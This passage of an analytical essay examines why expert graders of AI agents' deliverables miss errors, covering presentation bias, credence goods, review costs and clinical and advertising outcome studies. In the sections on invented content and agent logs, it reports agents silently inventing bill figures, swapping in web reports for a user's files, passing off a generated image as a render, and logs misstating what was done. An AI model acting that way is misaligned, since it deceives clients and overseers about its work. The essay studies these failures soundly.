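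Majority voting can make a panel more likely than a single reviewer to miss a fatal error. Suppose three reviewers each have a 29% chance of noticing the error, independently of one another. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them notices it, but the Remote Labor Index goes by the majority, and the chance that two or more notice it is only 20%. Majority voting cancels out random harshness and leniency, but it also overrules a grader who is alone in seeing the problem.

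Spreadsheet inspectors do better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, but still miss a lot. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, three of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 10% of participants, and nobody found all 14.

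In one of Panko's own experiments, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If each person's misses had been independent of the others', teams would have found about 95%. The actual figures would result if 16% of errors were invisible to everyone and each person had a 75% chance of finding each of the rest. That split is probably too sharp, since Panko reports that teams helped a great deal with the hardest errors, but people evidently tended to miss the same ones.

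Experts also miss many errors in documents written by AI. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average a physician failed to fix two thirds of those. Only one physician fixed all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed a similar share of major errors in papers written by people, so the experiment doesn't show that AI's errors are harder to spot.

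Checking sometimes works much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word may be easier to notice than a mistake in a fluent sentence because it often leaves an odd phrase.

### Invented content

One example of invented content is GPT-5.5's bathroom picture for the Remote Labor Index. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, but the picture came from an image generator, not a 3D model. Software calculates a genuine render from a 3D model, so a bath that fits in the picture should also fit in the room. A client who ordered a bath based on GPT-5.5's picture might find that it doesn't fit.

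The Center for AI Safety, which calls the render faked, doesn't report that its human evaluators mistook it for a genuine one. But people who looked only at the picture could easily miss the problem, and evaluators in the original study spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement.

Agents can invent data as well as pictures. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agent set-ups doing 16 work tasks. One agent couldn't read the numbers in photographed bills, so it put plausible made-up ones in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the user's company reports, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Newer agents can read photographed bills far more reliably, but they can still run into a file they can't open.

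Wang and colleagues could see what had happened because they had a record of every action and screen. Someone grading the spreadsheet would have to compare it with the bills to notice the problem. The swapped reports would be harder to detect, because a public report found online may well contain the same numbers as the user's copy. The deliverable could then be correct, and the client would have no warning that the agent might also swap out a confidential file that has no public copy.

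Experts sometimes miss invented content even when it is easy to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Anyone could have looked the cases up, but a busy reader has little reason to check a citation in the normal format.

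### Presentation taken for substance

GDPval's first results show how much presentation can matter. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout. GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, such as calculating correctly and following instructions, but scored only 39.0%. Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did better on plain text, which has little layout to judge.

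This doesn't prove that attractive layouts fooled the graders, who could consider style and appearance and may have thought that a correct but badly laid-out report really was worse. Claude also had a file-creation feature that may have helped it.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons for preferring the human's work and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and Claude mainly because it didn't follow instructions fully. But graders could only write about problems they noticed, so an error they all missed, such as a wrong growth rate in a polished slide deck, wouldn't appear in the analysis.

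The team also gave GPT-5 a long general prompt, mostly about formatting and checking, with instructions to use common fonts, avoid unusual characters, convert every document into images and look at each page before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Human graders' preference for GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points.

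Part of that gain is real quality. A client can't use a table with black squares over the figures, and a chart that runs off the slide may hide a number the client needs. The prompt also told the agent to match each instruction in the brief to the part of the deliverable that addressed it, which could catch a missing section. The rest may come from graders who trust tidy work more. To separate the two, a tester could show experts the same analysis in a plain but legible layout and in a polished one, then do the same with an analysis that contains a serious error. If the experts were less likely to notice the error in the polished version, they would be treating good presentation as evidence of sound analysis.

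### When polish becomes cheap

Judging work by its appearance used to be fairly sensible, because formatting a report carefully took time and skill, so it was some evidence that the author had also taken care over the figures. AI can format a report well with little effort, whether or not the figures are right.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, studied a similar problem in hiring and startup investment. In their model, someone with expertise *e<sub>n</sub>* writes a pitch of quality

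$$s = a + e_n + e_g + \epsilon$$

where *a* is effort, *e<sub>g</sub>* is the improvement that AI brings and *ε* is noise. The evaluator sees only *s* but wants to know *e<sub>n</sub>*. Everyone chooses the same effort in the model's equilibrium, so the share of the evaluator's uncertainty that the pitch removes is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_{ng})^2}{\sigma_n^2\,(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2 + 2\sigma_{ng} + \sigma_\epsilon^2)}$$

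Here *σ<sub>n</sub>²*, *σ<sub>g</sub>²* and *σ<sub>ε</sub>²* are the variances of expertise, AI's boost and the noise. The covariance *σ<sub>ng</sub>* is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps non-experts more.

Suppose expertise and the noise in a pitch both have a variance of 1. Without AI, the pitch removes half of an evaluator's uncertainty about the writer's expertise. Suppose AI then improves pitches by an amount that varies between writers, with a variance of 0.25. If non-experts gain more, so that the covariance between the AI boost and expertise is −0.25, the pitch removes only 32% of the uncertainty. If experts gain more, with a covariance of 0.4, it removes 64%. AI can therefore make evaluators better or worse at judging expertise, depending on whose pitches it improves most.

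In the experiments, access to ChatGPT made pitches better but more alike, and evaluators' errors in judging the writers' expertise rose by 4–9%. Evaluators also wanted more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate.

Pitches aren't deliverables, but the same reasoning applies if we replace expertise with the soundness of the work. GPT-5's work was relatively accurate but badly formatted. A formatting prompt that removes black squares from accurate work brings the grade closer to the work's real value. The same prompt would do harm if it mainly helped agents whose figures were wrong.

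### Guessing who made the work

GDPval's graders didn't know which deliverable came from the AI, but they may have recognised it by its style. Studies of other kinds of writing suggest that experts can often identify AI writing, though not reliably. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another study, in which participants recognised 73% of GPT's replies to patients but only 50% of doctors' replies.

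Suppose graders guess correctly which of two deliverables is the AI's with probability *r*, and their opinion of AI turns a share *p* of verdicts against whichever one they suspect. Wrong guesses hurt the human's work instead, so the AI's net loss is

$$rp - (1-r)p = (2r-1)p$$

If *r* is 60% and *p* is 10%, the AI loses two percentage points, compared with ten if graders know which work is the AI's, as they do on the Remote Labor Index. So imperfect blinding removes most of the bias in this example. It would remove less if graders could spot the AI's work more easily with a person's work beside it, and it would remove none in cases where Grok referred to itself by name.

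A grader who distrusts AI may overlook good work, so experts can miss merits as well as defects. If graders came to assume that AI's calculations were correct, they could also overlook errors in them.

### Defects that show only in use, or never

Some qualities are visible at once, such as the colours of a slide deck. Others show only in use. A financial model may look fine until someone changes the interest rate and the totals stay the same. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind, credence qualities, which the buyer can't judge even after normal use and has to take on trust. For example, a patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix may recover just as well as one who needed the operation.

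Much professional work is partly a credence good. A client may never learn that a contract lacked a clause, because the dispute that would have made it matter never arose. Experts can judge many things that the client can't, which is a good reason to have them grade the work, but they can't judge everything by reading the result. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can check a made-up citation, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling case that it left out. The only way to find the omission is to redo the work. GDPval's graders spend an average of 109 minutes on a task that is new to them, about a quarter of the time the professional needed to complete it, so they can't redo the work in that time.

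The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are especially hard to spot. Panko writes that inspectors rarely notice them in spreadsheets, particularly those caused by misunderstanding the situation. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewing physicians in one of Biro and colleagues' experiments caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This may be because physicians know what a reply to a patient should contain, while someone inspecting an unfamiliar spreadsheet may not know which costs it should include.

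Sellers of credence goods also have an incentive to put less effort into whatever nobody will check when they earn the same for sound and unsound work. Training an agent on graders' verdicts creates similar pressure, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to look correct to human judges, but work that is hard to check can look correct and still be wrong.

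### Facts that only the client knows

Suppose a charity asks an agent for a report to a donor, and the agent includes an accurate, well-designed chart showing that 14% of spending goes on overheads. If the donor refuses to fund charities that spend more than 10%, the charity would want the report to explain the figure. A grader who doesn't know about the donor's rule would see nothing wrong.

How well a lesson teaches depends on its audience. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) point out in *EduPanel* that a detailed mathematical explanation of neural networks may suit an advanced student but overwhelm a beginner. Their automated judge of teaching videos therefore receives a profile of the intended student, including what the student already knows. Without this profile, graders would have to judge the video for an imagined student.

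GDPval avoids some of this problem by giving the agent unusually complete briefs. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Real clients' briefs are often more like the short ones. An outside grader who has only the short brief can't tell whether the agent guessed correctly.

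### Habits that a whole profession shares

Graders hired from the right occupation share its habits as well as its knowledge. Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' notes as an answer key for testing AI-written ones, so they had AI models compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. AI models may be too strict as auditors, and a concise note can reasonably leave things out. But if clinicians routinely omit a fact that matters, a clinician grading an agent's note probably won't object when the agent omits it too. A note that includes the fact may even lose marks for being wordy.

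Spreadsheets probably have the same problem. Panko cites intensive inspections that found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use, and notes that organisations rarely inspect spreadsheets this closely. It is therefore normal for a professional's spreadsheet to contain an undiscovered error. Published research also contains missed errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 AI papers and considered 86 of the mistakes substantive.

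Professional habits also affect which errors graders look for. An accountant who has trained juniors knows to check for swapped digits and forgotten invoices, but may not think to check whether a recorded invoice exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes this argument about research, where AI's errors may not resemble the human errors reviewers know how to find.

### How single replies compare

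Some of these blind spots also affect turn-level preferences, in which a rater chooses between two replies. Grading the whole deliverable helps with some and makes others worse.

| Blind spot | Does turn-level rating have it? | Effect of grading the whole deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Yes. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links. | Reduces it if graders trace the work back to its sources, but worsens it if they see only a finished picture or report |
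| Presentation taken for substance | Yes, mainly through fluent wording | Probably worsens it, because layout and charts can also impress graders, though experts can recompute the figures |
| Guessing the author | Less. Both replies come from AI, though raters may recognise a model's style. | Worsens it when the other deliverable is a person's |
| Defects that show only in use | Yes | Reduces it, because graders can try out a finished spreadsheet or game |
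| Defects that never show | Yes | Keeps it, unless graders redo the work |
| Facts only the client knows | Much less, when the rater is also the user | Worsens it, because an outside expert replaces the user |
| Professional habits | Less. Crowdworkers come from many backgrounds, but they also lack an expert's knowledge. | Worsens it when all the graders share the same training |

### More time, checklists and source files

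Giving graders more time would probably help the Remote Labor Index's evaluators, who work quickly, but it may do less for GDPval's. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the major errors in a paper, although they spent almost exactly as long on it as GDPval's graders take on a new task. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they averaged 117 minutes with training and 109 without. Panko recommends inspecting for no more than about an hour at a time, because tired inspectors find far fewer errors. A second hour of grading is therefore more useful after a break or from another person.

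General training and experience don't seem to help much either. Training had only small effects in the *BMJ* trial. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from a single trial that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. In one spreadsheet experiment that Panko cites, experienced users finished sooner but found no more errors.

Telling reviewers exactly what to look for is more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used a checklist tool. On average, they correctly judged 6.39 of nine aspects of a paper's reporting, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges also got better at spotting omissions when they first listed the facts a note should contain and then looked for each one, but their two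 methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with a missing fact.

Graders can best catch invented content by opening the source files. They could pick five figures at random and trace each one back to an input file. If the agent invented a share *x* of the figures, the chance that the sample includes at least one invented figure is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>5</sup>. That is 67% when a fifth of the figures are invented, but only 10% when 2% are. This check would almost certainly catch the agent that made up the numbers on the bills, but it would probably miss a single crucial invented number in a long report, so graders should also trace the figures that the conclusion depends on.

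A log of the agent's work can also help, if it records what the agent did rather than what it was supposed to do. Wang and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agents' steps, and the summaries often just repeated the user's instructions. One summary described a script for extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries.

### Testing the graders with planted errors

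A tester could slip deliverables with known errors into the normal grading and count how many the graders catch. This wouldn't make graders better at spotting errors, but it would show how much to trust their scores. Suppose graders find a fatal error in 15% of an agent's deliverables and catch 60% of the planted fatal errors. The true share is then about 25%. If they catch only 29%, like the *BMJ*'s reviewers, it is about 52%. Testers can't calculate this correction from how often graders agree with each other.

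Dong and colleagues had 12 experts rate teaching videos with help from an AI judge. Without telling the experts, they changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score, and these ratings separated altered scores from unaltered ones with an accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the experts were using the AI critically, but they were far from infallible.

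It is hard to choose which errors to plant. Dong and colleagues discarded altered scores if an expert would need knowledge from outside the video to recognise the error. This made the test fair, but it excluded defects that depend on facts the grader doesn't have. Planted errors may also differ from the ones people really make. In earlier studies, spreadsheet-checking software caught 50–80% of planted errors, but it caught fewer than 1% of natural ones in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). Most of the natural errors were planning mistakes that the developers had made before they typed a formula. Human inspectors still found about half of them.

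For AI agents, testers could use natural errors by giving new graders deliverables that clients later found to be faulty. This would test the graders on mistakes that testers might not think to plant, though not on mistakes that clients never discover.

### Adding a different specialist

A second expert helps most when they miss different things from the first. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much this can matter for AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, but together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

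The same reasoning supports using graders from different professions. Two architects might both admire the bathroom render, while a 3D artist would be more likely to open the 3D model behind it. Two accountants might both accept a tax treatment that a tax lawyer would question. An outsider is also less likely to share the profession's habits, but may mistake a sensible convention for an error.

An AI reviewer could help human experts by checking for errors that people find tedious to look for. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors planted in scientific papers. People would still have to confirm the findings. In *To Err Is Human*, researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI had flagged and found that 17% were not mistakes.

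GDPval's original method already uses three paid experts to grade each deliverable, so replacing one with a specialist from a neighbouring field would add little cost. But their verdicts would also have to be combined differently. If a tax lawyer finds a serious error that two accountants missed, averaging the three scores gives the accountants' verdicts more weight than the lawyer's. The graders should instead pool and check their findings before deciding whether a client could safely use the work.

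## From a good grade to a good outcome

A grader can judge a deliverable correctly and the client can still gain nothing from it. As a formula, the outcome value *V* is

$$V = uB - M - R - F - L$$

Here *B* is the benefit of using sound work, and *u* is 1 if the client uses the deliverable and 0 otherwise. *M* is the cost of making it, *R* the cost of reviewing it, *F* the cost of fixing or redoing it, and *L* the average loss from errors nobody catches. A flawless market report that arrives the day after the board meeting has a *u* of 0, so the client loses whatever they spent on making and reviewing it.

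An agent helps only if *V* is higher than the value of the client's next best option. A client who would otherwise hire a professional has to compare *V* with the value of the professional's work, which also costs money and may contain errors. For a client who would otherwise not get the work done, *V* only has to be above zero.

When an expert judges an agent's work at least as good as a professional's, a good outcome follows if five other things are true:

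1. The brief stated what the client really needed.
2. The grader could see everything that matters to the result.
3. The client uses the work.
4. Checking and repairing the work costs less than doing it afresh.
5. Rare failures don't cost more than the ordinary successes save.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't settle most of these questions, because no client used the agents' deliverables. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine and advertising, where researchers have compared grades with later outcomes.

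### Grading the notes or seeing the patient

Testing whether graders see what matters requires someone who knows more about the client's situation than they do. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, ran such a test at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it where they agreed with a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and graded both the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also graded the plans for 59 patients, using only the written records.

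The two groups of graders disagreed about those 59 patients. By the academics' grades, the AI's advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from about 63%. By the treating physicians' grades, the share fell by less than four points, from 93%, which could easily be chance. The academics also picked the revised plan as the less harmful one more often than the original, by 25 points. The treating physicians picked the original more often, by seven points, which could also be chance.

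The academics may have been right. Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the academics expected to benefit more from the extra care that the AI recommended. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The researchers picked these 59 patients partly because the treating physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful, so the figures don't describe ordinary visits.

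Across a broader sample of 450 patients, the treating physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after reading the advice, and nearly always reported that it helped.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A better plan should include tests for the patients who turn out to be ill and fewer for everyone else. With the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who didn't have malaria (down 3.8 percentage points). But they ordered more needless tests for urinary tract infections (up 3.7 points) and anaemia (up 5.1 points), and they missed about as many real cases as before.

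When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, instead of the health worker's version, its advice improved. But this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

GDPval's graders are in much the same position as the academics, because they have the brief and the files but have never met the client. If the Kano results carry over to office work, an agent could improve its grades considerably by producing plans that read better but suit the people they are for about as well as before.

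### Whether anyone uses the work

Good advice doesn't help if the person who receives it ignores it. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool that checks clinicians' records during a visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those visits, ignored it in 23.2%, and followed part of it in the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

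Managers can change how much people use such advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier study of the tool at the same clinics. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as those who couldn't. Penda then appointed staff to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers, and the number of uncorrected problems fell substantially. Penda had also made the tool faster, so coaching may not explain all of the drop. But an expert who graded only the alerts would have missed much of what made them useful.

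### What checking costs

Someone who receives an agent's deliverable has to find out whether it is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try each GDPval task first. The model takes *M* minutes to produce the deliverable, and the professional takes *R* minutes to review it. With probability *w*, the work is good enough to use. Otherwise, the professional does the task from scratch, which takes *H* minutes. The average time per task is therefore

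$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

and the speed-up is *H* divided by *T*. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%, so

$$\frac{H}{T} = \frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} \approx \frac{404}{360} \approx 1.12$$

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, but trying it first would save only about 44 minutes on a nearly seven-hour job.

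The professional breaks even when *T* equals *H*, which happens when

$$w = \frac{M+R}{H} = \frac{113.5}{404} \approx 28\%$$

GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% was well below that level. Trying the model first would have slowed the work, with a speed-up of 0.87.

Nearly all of the break-even figure comes from review. If GPT-5 produced its work instantly, the speed-up would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14, but if review took half as long, it would rise to 1.32. A deliverable that is easy to check, for example because each figure links to its source, can therefore be worth more than a slightly better one that is harder to check. The win-or-tie rate doesn't directly measure how easy a deliverable is to check.

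The professional could also keep asking for new attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *w* of being good enough, the professional needs 1/*w* attempts on average, so the average time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39, and the break-even win rate is still 28%. But the attempts may not be independent. If GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and never on the others, a second attempt always wastes time. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would probably improve the instructions after a failed attempt and review the next one faster.

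Using averages also overstates the speed-up, because models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose half of the tasks take a person 100 minutes and half take 708 minutes, and the agent wins on 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones. The average task still takes 404 minutes, and the average win rate is still 39%. But the professional has to redo more of the long tasks, so the speed-up falls from 1.12 to about 1.03.

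Other simplifications understate GPT-5's speed-up. The formula omits the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing a professional's work. If that review also took 109 minutes, the speed-up would be about 1.20. The formula also treats every losing deliverable as useless, but only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were losses that experts rated unfit for use. A client who redid only those would work about 2.2 times as fast, but would sometimes get weaker work than a professional's.

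Much of the remaining work needs editing rather than a fresh start. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of a job to rate AI models' work on text-based tasks from that job, on a scale from 1 to 9. The raters judged how a hypothetical manager would see the work. Scores of 1 to 3 meant that it wasn't useful, 4 to 6 that it was useful after edits, and 7 to 9 that it was usable without edits. In more than 17,000 evaluations of over 40 models, about 60% of the outputs scored 7 or higher.

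But a score of 7 means only "minimally sufficient". The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to their data imply that, for a task that takes a person an hour, about 63% of outputs are at least minimally sufficient, 52% are at least average and 28% are superior. So how much an agent saves depends heavily on how good the client needs the work to be. The manager was also imaginary, and nobody used the work. Mertens and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as the share of jobs that AI could automate, partly because of "last mile" costs, such as adapting a model to a particular firm.

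These calculations assume that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. GDPval's graders had a professional's deliverable to compare with the model's, but a client who tries the agent first has nothing to compare it with. In Kano, the health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

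### Rare, expensive errors

The same formula works for money. On an average GDPval task, a professional's work costs $361, a review costs $86, and GPT-5's attempt costs about 76 cents. With a 39% win rate, the client saves about $54 per task, and would break even at a win rate of 24%.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The following extension is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often such mistakes get past a reviewer. Suppose that a share *p* of tasks contain an error that the reviewer misses, and that each such error costs the client *D* dollars. The average saving is then

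$$\text{saving} = wH - M - R - pD$$

A newer agent might have a win rate of 74%, roughly the best result on the GDPval team's poster. If the other costs are unchanged and there are no hidden errors, the client saves 0.74 × $361 − $0.76 − $86, or about $180 per task. If 1% of tasks contain a hidden error, the saving disappears when the average error costs about $18,000.

| Tasks with a hidden error | Error cost that cancels the saving, 39% win rate | Error cost that cancels the saving, 74% win rate |
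|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $54,000 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $10,800 | $36,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $5,400 | $18,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $1,080 | $3,600 |

Anna's missed deadline could have cost her $37,500 in tax. One mistake of that size in about 200 tasks would cancel the better agent's savings. Reprinting an office party poster with the wrong date might cost $20, so even frequent mistakes like that would hardly matter. Two agents with the same grades can therefore have very different outcome values, depending on what their clients use them for.

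Professionals also make mistakes that nobody catches, so *p* should count only the agent's additional errors. If a tax adviser would have missed the deadline just as often, the mistake is no reason to prefer the adviser.

We can't estimate *p* from GDPval's results, because nobody rated the severity of errors in the work that won or tied. The test is also too small to rule out serious errors. Even if an agent made none on the 220 published tasks, and graders would have noticed any that occurred, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. At $18,000 per error, that rate would cost about $240 per task on average, more than the $180 saving.

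### Growth in use

OpenAI's December 2026 study of its business customers is the closest anyone has come to comparing GDPval scores with later behaviour. It found only a weak correlation (0.34) between GDPval gains and growth in use of the most advanced models. Even a strong correlation would show only that people sent more requests to these models. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet three times because the first two were wrong sends three times as many requests as someone who gets a correct one straight away. Requests may also rise because a company tells its staff to use AI, or because a new model replaces an old one as the default. Newsroom America reported that requests to the most advanced models grew 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Much of the growth therefore probably came from people switching models for work they already gave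 to AI. They may have switched because the new models did that work better, but counting requests can't confirm it.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

A research idea is a deliverable whose value depends on what happens when someone carries it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language models, from either a human expert or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

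| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after execution | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the experts' ideas when judged as proposals. After execution, the AI's ideas scored lower than the experts' on every measure, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the experts' did, and this difference in decline was statistically significant. On most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score after execution.

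The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished papers could see whether it had. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage.

Some ideas changed when researchers carried them out. One AI proposal earned praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced a planned human study in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas, but the results were much the same when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

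The final scores are also expert grades, so the study doesn't measure what the research was ultimately worth. But the later reviewers had seen experimental results. Their verdicts are a warning about grading business plans, strategies and other deliverables that someone still has to carry out. This applies less to a set of accounts, since the grader can check most of what matters in the file itself.

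### Better notes and the same patients

The Penda Health studies followed patients after their visits. In the earlier one, 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits. By these grades, clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded that study and took part in the analysis.

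The randomised trial was independent of OpenAI, apart from computing credits and technical help that OpenAI gave Penda. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, and the panel of physicians graded records from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

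Patients in both groups fared about the same. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

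These results don't show that the grades were wrong, because the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as halving the failure rate from 2% to 1%. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so even perfect care could have helped only a few patients within two weeks. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be well worth the tool's cost of four cents per visit. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

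But the physicians' ratings were a poor guide to how much patients would gain, since a reader who saw only the ratings might reasonably have expected a visible improvement in patients' health. The tool may also have prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which would raise the ratings given by anyone who judges care from the notes.

The clearest gain was a drop in antibiotic spending, which the panel's ratings didn't cover. Spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the cost of running the model, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

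### Advertisements and clicks

Advertisers can measure an ad's results within days. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had people work with AI agents on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Members of the public, not advertising experts, rated the text and images on a seven-point scale. Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times.

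The ratings modestly predicted results. An ad whose text scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average ad and one in the top sixth) had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, or about 107 clicks where the average ad would get 100. An image rated one standard deviation higher went with a 3.9% lower cost per click, a saving of about 30 cents, so a $10,000 budget would buy roughly 1,350 clicks instead of 1,300.

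The think tank wanted people to read its report, and a click is only a step towards that. But a real member of the audience chose to click, without knowing that anyone was grading the ad.

Grades on separate qualities can mislead, as a companion paper, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), shows. It compared ads from human–AI teams with ads from pairs of people. Raters preferred the human–AI teams' text and the human pairs' images, and the two kinds of ad performed about equally well overall on X. A client who judged the text alone would have chosen the human–AI teams and got no more from each ad. Those teams did produce 50% more per worker, which reduced the cost of making each ad. In the formula for outcome value, that lowers *M*, which a quality grade doesn't measure. Ju and Aral describe the links between ratings and field results in this paper as marginal and not statistically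 significant, so the 7.0% figure should be treated with some caution.

### Turning grades into dollars

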